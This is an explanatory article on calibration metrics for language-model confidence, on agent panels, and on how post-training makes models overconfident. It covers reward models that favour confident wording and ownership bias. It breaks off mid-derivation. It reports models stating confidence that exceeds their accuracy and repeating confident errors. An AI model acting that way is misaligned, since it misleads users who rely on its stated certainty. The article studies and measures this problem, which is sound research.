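# Calibrated confidence from groups of language-model agents, and the overconfidence of preference-trained models

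## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and many people now use language models to answer questions. An answer is more useful when it comes with a probability that it is correct, because the reader can then decide whether to rely on it or check it first. Some systems put the same question to a group of agents, called a panel, and combine their answers. Each agent is an instance of a language model with its own prompt, role or underlying model.

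Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and three say yes while two say no. A common rule, which Jiang (2026) describes in *DiscoUQ*, uses the majority's share of the vote as the probability that its answer is right. A three-to-two vote gives 60%, and a four-to-one vote gives 80%. But majorities in three-to-two votes aren't necessarily right 60% of the time. To check, one has to collect many questions with that split and count how often the majority was right. If it was right on 75 of 100 questions, the 60% figure was too low, and if it was right on 45, the figure was too high.

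### Calibration and discrimination

A model or panel is calibrated when its confidence agrees with the share of its answers that turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the answer given, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The condition concerns groups of answers, and it leaves open which 20 are wrong. Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy on average.

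Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' scale. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

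A model can be well calibrated without being able to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer 70% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this degenerate case as a reason to report both numbers. In the opposite case, a model is right half the time and gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and a cutoff at 97% would catch all its mistakes, but anyone who took the 95% at face value would be badly misled.

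### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute the ECE, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence inside each bin. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ the total. Say a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The gap is 0.20 in one bin and zero in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

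The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both measures. The table scores the same 200 answers three times, changing only the confidence attached to the two groups.

| Confidence for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
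|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as first given | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60%, the true accuracies | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

The ECE does not distinguish the last two rows, although the confidences in the final row no longer show which answers were more likely to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that giving the true probability earns the best expected score. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $p$, the expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$.

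*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that a proper score also splits into parts, one of which is calibration error. In the table, correcting 90% to 70% saves 0.02, which is the square of the 0.20 gap (0.04) multiplied by the half of the answers it affects. The rest of the score depends on accuracy and on how well confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. A Brier score can therefore be low just because the questions were easy. A model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% scores 0.0475 with no discrimination. For this reason, careful evaluations report all three measures together.

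Binning can also make calibration error look smaller or larger than it is. If a bin holds 50 answers at 91% confidence, all right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 95%. The bin shows no error, although the model is overconfident in the answers it is most sure of. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning makes a model's calibration error look smaller than it is. On small samples, the error often looks larger instead. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times and found that the ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, systematically showed large errors that did not exist. Chance moves each bin's accuracy above or below its confidence, and because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, gaps in opposite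 directions add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 40 answers with a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy will differ from the true one by about five percentage points on average.

In those simulations, bins that held equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that, without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can reliably estimate the true calibration error, however large the sample. With five agents and a yes-or-no question, the majority's vote share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so each value can have its own bin. But sampling noise remains, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE between two methods, measured on a few hundred questions, is weak evidence that one is better.

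These measures require only a confidence level and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and most question-answering benchmarks supply both. Developers still seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

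### When a system may decline to answer

Many systems can pass a question to a person when their confidence falls below a threshold set by the designer. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. An accuracy-coverage curve plots accuracy on those questions against coverage as the threshold moves. In the worked example, a threshold above 60% keeps half the questions and raises accuracy from 65% to 70%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the best possible ordering, in which every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example, that ordering would give 100% accuracy up to 65% coverage. The system reaches only 70% at half coverage, which shows that an AUROC of 0.55 helps little in practice.

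Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. The curve plots either accuracy, where a larger area is better, or the error rate, called risk, where a smaller area is better. Another summary is the coverage a system can reach at a fixed accuracy. Jiang found that a five-agent panel using vote share alone could answer 40.4% of 746 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, with at least 95% accuracy.

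Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good curve, since the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Calibration does make the threshold easier to choose. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, answering only at 80% or above keeps the error rate at or below 20%. Otherwise, the designer must find the cutoff by testing on labelled questions. Leaving the model to decide when to abstain is risky, because *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models failed to abstain even though their stated confidence remained as informative as before.

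### Three sources of confidence in a single model

Each agent has to supply a confidence before a panel can combine them. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts existing methods for estimating a single model's confidence into three families.

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers usually take the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. On a multiple-choice question, they can read off the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and take the probability of the token "true". Many commercial interfaces do not expose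 token probabilities. These probabilities also measure how likely a particular wording is, so a model that could phrase one fact in several ways spreads its probability over all of them.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model outputs when prompted for it, as a percentage or in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and mapped it to numbers between 0 and 1. Verbalized confidence can be collected through any text interface, and it is the only one of the three measures that an ordinary user sees.

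Agreement among repeated samples, also called self-consistency, measures confidence by asking a model the same question several times and taking the share of responses that match the chosen answer. The responses can differ because the model picks its tokens with some randomness. More samples require more computation.

The best confidence signal for ranking answers depends on the task. In a content-moderation benchmark, *Safety-Flag* (2026), token probabilities ranked errors best for all six models tested, and agreement among samples was weaker than verbalized confidence. Luo and colleagues found nearly the reverse on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For one small model, the area under the risk curve (lower is better) was 0.56 with verbalized confidence, 0.55 with token probabilities and 0.37 with agreement among eight samples. This is probably because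 moderation ends in a short label whose probability can be interpreted on its own, while the HotPotQA token probabilities covered a whole chain of reasoning, most of which is phrasing. A calibration figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal was used. Studies such as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) now score several signals side by side.

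### Post-hoc calibration

Raw confidence from any of these sources can be badly scaled. Post-hoc calibration uses held-out questions with known answers to fit a function from raw confidence to observed accuracy, without changing the model. Three such functions are standard.

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single parameter $T$ before they become probabilities. For a single stated confidence $s$, this means dividing the log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, by $T$. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% and one of 99% becomes 91%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. The added number matters when a model says 90% and is right 40% of the time, because temperature scaling of a single confidence cannot move it from above 50% to below. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes, and it needs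 more data because it isn't restricted to a fixed formula.

Temperature scaling, the simplest of these methods, often does well. On a 110-layer image classifier, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. For language models used as content moderators, *Safety-Flag* reports that one fitted temperature reduced the ECE of token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the method fails if the calibration set is so small that it happens to contain no errors. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, and the "calibrated" model becomes completely certain. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this.

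All three functions are monotone as normally fitted, so an answer with higher raw confidence never ends up below one that had less. If the order does not change, right answers rank against wrong ones as before, and the AUROC and the accuracy-coverage curve stay the same. In the worked example, correcting 90% to 70% removed the whole calibration error and left the AUROC at 0.55. Luo and colleagues found an extreme case on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature for one overconfident model was about 47.9, which compressed confidences between 50% and 100% into the range from 50% to 62% without changing the risk-coverage curve.

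Some recalibration methods do change the ranking slightly. Isotonic regression can give several answers the same confidence and so lose part of the ranking. Temperature scaling over many answer options can swap the order of a few questions, because the top option's probability also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options. Rabanser and Papernot found such effects too limited to close much of the gap to the ideal ordering. In their image-classification tests, averaging five separately trained networks reduced that gap most, since the average brings in information that no single network's score contains. This gives some reason to hope that a panel of agents could do more than rescale one model's confidence, though five separately trained networks differ from one another more than five prompts to the same model do.

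### Training stages, votes and debates

How confident a model sounds depends partly on how its developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text. Any later training is called post-training, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found to raise accuracy but harm calibration. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether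 a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Panels differ in whether their members see each other's work. In a voting panel, each agent answers alone and the system counts the votes. Jiang gave five copies of one model different roles, including a devil's advocate and a systematic verifier, and let none of them read the others' answers. In a debate, agents exchange arguments and may change their answers. Elahi and colleagues study a small debate in which two agents answer, read each other's reasoning and answer again, which leaves four answers and four confidences to combine. Answering alone does not make votes statistically independent, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to be wrong on the same questions. Debate adds another source of dependence, since an agent may simply adopt the conclusion of an argument it reads.

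## How post-training changes the calibration of a language model

Researchers noticed early that base models and post-trained models differ in calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed that base models can become better calibrated on multiple-choice questions as they grow. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then reported that RLHF had hurt GPT-4's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call that report an exception, because later releases stopped reporting calibration. Most of what researchers know about the effect comes from open-weight models, whose developers often publish both a base version and a post-trained "instruct" version of the same model.

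### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Training a base model minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so good calibration is unsurprising when an answer is a single letter, which the loss scores directly. Good calibration is harder to explain on open questions, because a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the loss scores each wording separately rather than the total probability of Paris.

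Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked whether base models are nonetheless calibrated about the meanings of their answers. They measured confidence by sampling repeatedly, grouping answers that mean the same thing, and taking the largest group's share. This is the same as the vote share of a panel made up of copies of one model with the same prompt, so their results bear directly on how reliable a vote share is as a measure of confidence.

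Their argument starts from a miscalibrated model. Suppose that, on the questions where the largest group holds 70% of the probability, that group is right only 60% of the time. One could scale down the probability of every wording in the largest group by the same factor and scale up everything else to compensate. If the group's new probability is $c$ and its accuracy is $a$, the average loss on these questions is

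$$L(c) = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c) + \text{constant},$$

where the constant covers the choice of wording and the split among the other answers, which the correction leaves alone. With $a = 0.6$, moving $c$ from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the first two terms from 0.696 to 0.673, and no other value does better. Any gap between confidence and accuracy thus leaves a saving on the table.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any model and any way of grouping answers, confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind would lower the loss. They also proved a version for models that are only nearly calibrated.

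The next step is to conjecture that training removes every such correction that the model could easily learn. A theorem by Błasiok and colleagues (2024) supports this conjecture, but it covers a simpler situation. It shows that if small networks can express a set of corrections, the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size has little to gain from them. Actual training may not find the best-fitting network. The conjecture must also hold on each test dataset separately, not just on average over the training text.

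A language model writes one token at a time, so to learn a correction that lowers the probability of Paris, it has to adjust the probability of each token so that the changes add up to the right total. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the largest group, given the question, the tokens so far and a candidate for the next token. To scale the group's probability by a factor $k$, the model must multiply the candidate's probability by $1 + (k-1)g$ and then renormalise. In the example $k$ is about 0.64, so before renormalising, a token that makes Paris certain loses 36% of its weight and a token that rules Paris out loses none.

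Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit on top of the model can make this adjustment if it has access to $g$. It is again a conjecture that real models learn to do so. The model must estimate $g$ before the first token, which means predicting its own distribution of answers from the question alone, but it does not need to know which answer is right.

If the argument is sound, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They may not be when they reason at length first, because a model that has to work through a maths problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training, so it should not harm calibration much. RLHF, DPO and RLVR optimise different objectives, so the argument gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated after them, although they still could be.

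### Testing the argument

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from two maths sets, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model saw five worked examples and then gave 50 answers per question. It answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning (a chain of thought). They measured calibration with a smoothed variant of the ECE.

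Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in phrases or sentences. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

Chain of thought broke the calibration of base models on both maths sets by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers, so its share understated its accuracy. Instruct models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A vote share can therefore overstate or understate accuracy, depending on the model and how hard the questions are.

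To test the mechanism, they trained a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The better the add-on predicted this distribution, the better calibrated the model was. This is only a correlation within one model family and one dataset, but it is consistent with the proposed mechanism.

The argument also explains why language models differ from the image classifier that Guo and colleagues found to be badly overconfident. People often keep training a classifier after its loss on new images starts to rise, because its accuracy is still improving, but they watch a language model's loss on new text closely and stop when it starts to rise. The argument covers only questions similar to the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,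 where the training text is often wrong.

### Six base models and their instruct versions

To measure the effect of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, using the token probabilities of the answer letters. They ran each instruct model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's replies.

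| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct with plain prompt | ECE, instruct with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
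| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy and calibration error both rose in every pair. The average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220, with tuning accounting for 0.131 of the increase and the template for 0.027. The split varies between models. The template accounts for about half of the increase in Llama 3.1 8B and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B.

The paper describes these scores as covering the model's confidence in all four options of each question, only one of which is right, but the reported values are hard to reconcile with that description. If Gemma 3 4B had put all its probability on one option each time and been right 58% of the time, its ECE over all four options would be about 0.21. The reported 0.421 is close to what the chosen answer alone would give. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained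 LLMs*, scored only the chosen answer, and their ECE for the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B on MMLU was 0.238, close to the 0.245 in the table. The comparison between base and instruct models holds either way, since every column uses the same method.

Luo, Wang and colleagues also compared the internal layers of Llama 3.1 8B with those of its instruct version. When the two models chose the same answer, their probabilities were similar through almost all the layers, but the instruct version ended up more confident. So post-training raises confidence even in answers that the base model would have given anyway. When the models chose different answers, their probabilities diverged sharply at a middle layer. A single temperature fitted on labelled questions cut the instruct model's ECE from 0.108 to 0.015, so the excess confidence must be fairly uniform across questions.

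The template seems to matter more when models answer in their own words. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and instruct models 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. In a test on three model families, the instruct versions with their chat templates made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base versions. Dropping the template removed 49% to 85% of the increase. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but its counts support this for only one of the three families, and only narrowly.

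### Ownership bias

The chat template also matters when someone asks a model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models a question with one proposed answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

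Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. The ECE was also higher, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Presenting the answer as the user's may therefore be a simple remedy. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

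On MMLU, the experimenters asked for a model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, so the answer attributed to the model was often one it would never have picked. The four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn. The proposed explanation is that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the experimenters chose it. The wording may also contribute a little, because the percentage prompt asks about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

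The bias also appeared with open-ended questions. On GSM8K, the average gap in confidence was between 10 and 20 points. For GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, the gap on MMLU was 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases. This is one of the few such measurements on a commercial model, but it cannot show what post-training did to GPT-5.2, which would require testing its base version.

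### Is stated confidence any better?

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the stated confidence of models tuned with human feedback was better calibrated than their token probabilities. If this held generally, post-training would make token probabilities less reliable, but ordinary users never see those and would have a better signal in the model's stated confidence. The results from 2026 only partly support this generalization.

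In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, instruct models' stated percentages had an ECE between 0.41 and 0.71, far above the token-probability figures in the table. But the comparison is uneven, because token probabilities for four options cannot add up to more than 100%, while stated percentages can, and three quarters of the options the models rated were wrong.

Luo, Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by scoring only the answer the model chose. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for Gemma 3 27B (0.184 against 0.238) and Qwen2.5 14B (0.153 against 0.167), but the higher ECE for Llama 3.1 8B (0.132 against 0.108). Any advantage of asking a model for its confidence is therefore modest and depends on the model.

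Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before post-training. The percentages the six base models gave had an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52, and post-training increased the error for all six. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument gives no reason to expect better, because it concerns how often a model produces an answer, not the confidence it states afterwards. The claim that base models are calibrated should be read as applying only to those frequencies.

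### Which stage does the harm

An instruct model has usually gone through several kinds of training, so comparing it with its base model doesn't show which kind harmed calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral 7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after further training with DPO. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, as the researchers' argument implies.

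Huang and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 8B through the four stages of Tülu 3, a training recipe whose data and intermediate models are public. They measured confidence using token probabilities adjusted for answer length. The table covers only answers with at least 95% confidence, and its last column shows the share of those answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Right, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Number wrong | Error rate among these answers |
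|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, but confident right answers also rose almost fourfold, so the error rate among confident answers is a better measure of calibration than the number of errors. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers. The base model met that standard, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO each raised the error rate by about four percentage points, and RLVR then raised it by about two more.

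The confidence measure falls when a model wraps its answer in a full sentence, because the extra words are less predictable. In a Mistral lineage that Huang and colleagues also tested, the supervised model wrote long answers and so made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for the base model. Answer lengths in the Tülu 3 series stayed at about three tokens, so its results are more reliable than the Mistral ones. The paper's accuracy results are also inconsistent. Post-training lowers Mistral 7B's accuracy in the pooled results but raises it on both datasets when they are reported separately.

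Instruct models also tended to repeat their confident errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the same questions, 68% of these errors came back with the same false answer. A measure based on agreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.78 with base models but 0.51 with instruct models, which is hardly better than guessing. A unanimous vote from a panel of copies of one instruct model may therefore show only that the copies share a mistake.

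The Tülu 3 results suggest that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration more than the theory implies. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports that the ECE of Llama 3 8B rose from 2.8% to 6.3% during a fine-tuning run, while accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%. This is probably because cross-entropy preserves calibration only on text like the training examples, and only until the model starts to memorise them. Memorising starts early in fine-tuning because the training sets are small.

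In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 4B on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The starting model, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.163. The ECE fell to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO. They conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning degrade calibration, but both lowered the ECE in this experiment. The experiment does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, at least on the seven tasks that the training data covered.

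*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides better evidence against RLVR. GRPO training on maths problems raised the confidence of Qwen3 8B and increased its calibration error on a 2024 mathematics competition from 0.312 to 0.362, though most of that error existed before this training. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) likewise found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did but left models overconfident. Its proposed explanation is that by the time a model has finished reasoning, it gives its final answer a very high probability in almost every sample, so there are hardly any cautious responses for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was also miscalibrated, both before and after RLVR.

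This evidence suggests that no single stage of post-training is responsible for miscalibration. The evidence that preference tuning harms calibration comes mainly from two model lineages. In the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues studied, DPO, a preference-tuning method, caused most of the miscalibration, while in Tülu 3 it caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning did.

Post-training can also change when confidence becomes informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths problems and measured its token-level confidence before and after it reasoned. After RLVR, confidence before reasoning had an AUROC of 0.32 for predicting whether a majority vote over the model's samples would solve the problem, down from 0.59 and worse than chance. Confidence over the finished reasoning was more useful, since keeping only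 the most confident tenth of the sampled solutions before the vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. Giving confident agents more weight in a vote could therefore help with one model and hurt with another, even when both started from the same weights and trained on the same problems.

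## Why preference training rewards confident answers

Preference training does not reward calibration, and researchers have proposed several ways it could produce overconfidence. The reward model may score confident wording higher, the optimization may turn a mild preference into near-certainty, and the people comparing responses may dislike hedging. A related explanation applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These explanations are compatible, but some predict higher stated confidence, while others predict token probabilities and vote shares that are too high.

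### Reward models and stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues first proposed that reward models favour stated confidence. They asked models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered much of the scale before RLHF or DPO but clustered at the top afterwards.

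To test whether the reward model was responsible, Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score, then attached random whole-number scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. They compared the reward model's scores under four conditions.

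| Condition | Responses compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen against rejected, no confidence scores | The chosen response usually wins |
| Reversed | Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | The rejected response wins far more often |
| Chosen only | The same chosen response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently wins |
| Rejected only | The same rejected response with high and with low confidence | High confidence consistently wins |

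The last condition matters most because a reward model should prefer the low-confidence version of a bad response. The third result is desirable, since high confidence suits a good response. Leng and colleagues found the same pattern in an ordinary reward model and in a DPO model, which can act as a reward model because its training implicitly assigns a score to every response. However, "rejected" on RewardBench means only that a response was the worse of two, and one of their examples is a sensible description of how to clean a car. The experiment therefore shows that these reward models favour high confidence regardless of quality, but not necessarily that they favour confident falsehoods.

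Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed this ambiguity by using questions with right and wrong answers. They tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a recent leaderboard, and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

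The results were more mixed when Fein and colleagues repeated the test with explicit confidence labels (low, medium or high). For each reward model, they measured the correlation between the label it scored highest and whether it had ranked the right answer first. A reward model that always favours high confidence would have a correlation of zero. The oldest model's correlation was zero, while the best model's was 0.35. Three models that shared a training pipeline but were built on different language models had correlations of 0.35, 0.18 and 0.07. So not all newer reward models favour high confidence indiscriminately, and the strength of the bias depends on more than the preference data.

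A biased reward model does not necessarily produce a biased language model. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. One run used ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored responses that stated a confidence. The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA when models answered directly. Accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on average confidence, and equals it if a model is overconfident in every bin.

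| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| Then PPO on ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| Then PPO with some confidence prompts | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |

Ordinary PPO raised this model's accuracy and hardly changed its stated confidence, so the ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, each with and without chain of thought). The paper nevertheless describes PPO as harming calibration. When training included confidence prompts, the model gave nearly the maximum confidence score every time, so its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. The reward model's bias seems to affect the language model mainly when training includes statements of confidence for the reward model to score.

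Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also found that RLHF alone left stated confidence unchanged. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on general prompts, with four runs per setting. Confidence rose only when they subtracted a penalty for long responses from the reward. As the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, mean stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up words.

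Confidence did not change in the runs without a penalty, but two details of the experiment weaken this as counter-evidence. The starting model was already an instruct model, so earlier preference training may have raised its confidence before the experiment began. The reward model was also the one with the correlation of 0.35, the best of the five that Fein and colleagues tested.

### Preference collapse

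Even a reward model with no liking for confident wording could make a language model overconfident, because of how RLHF uses the scores. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$, the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Writing the divergence out as an average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and collecting terms turns the objective into

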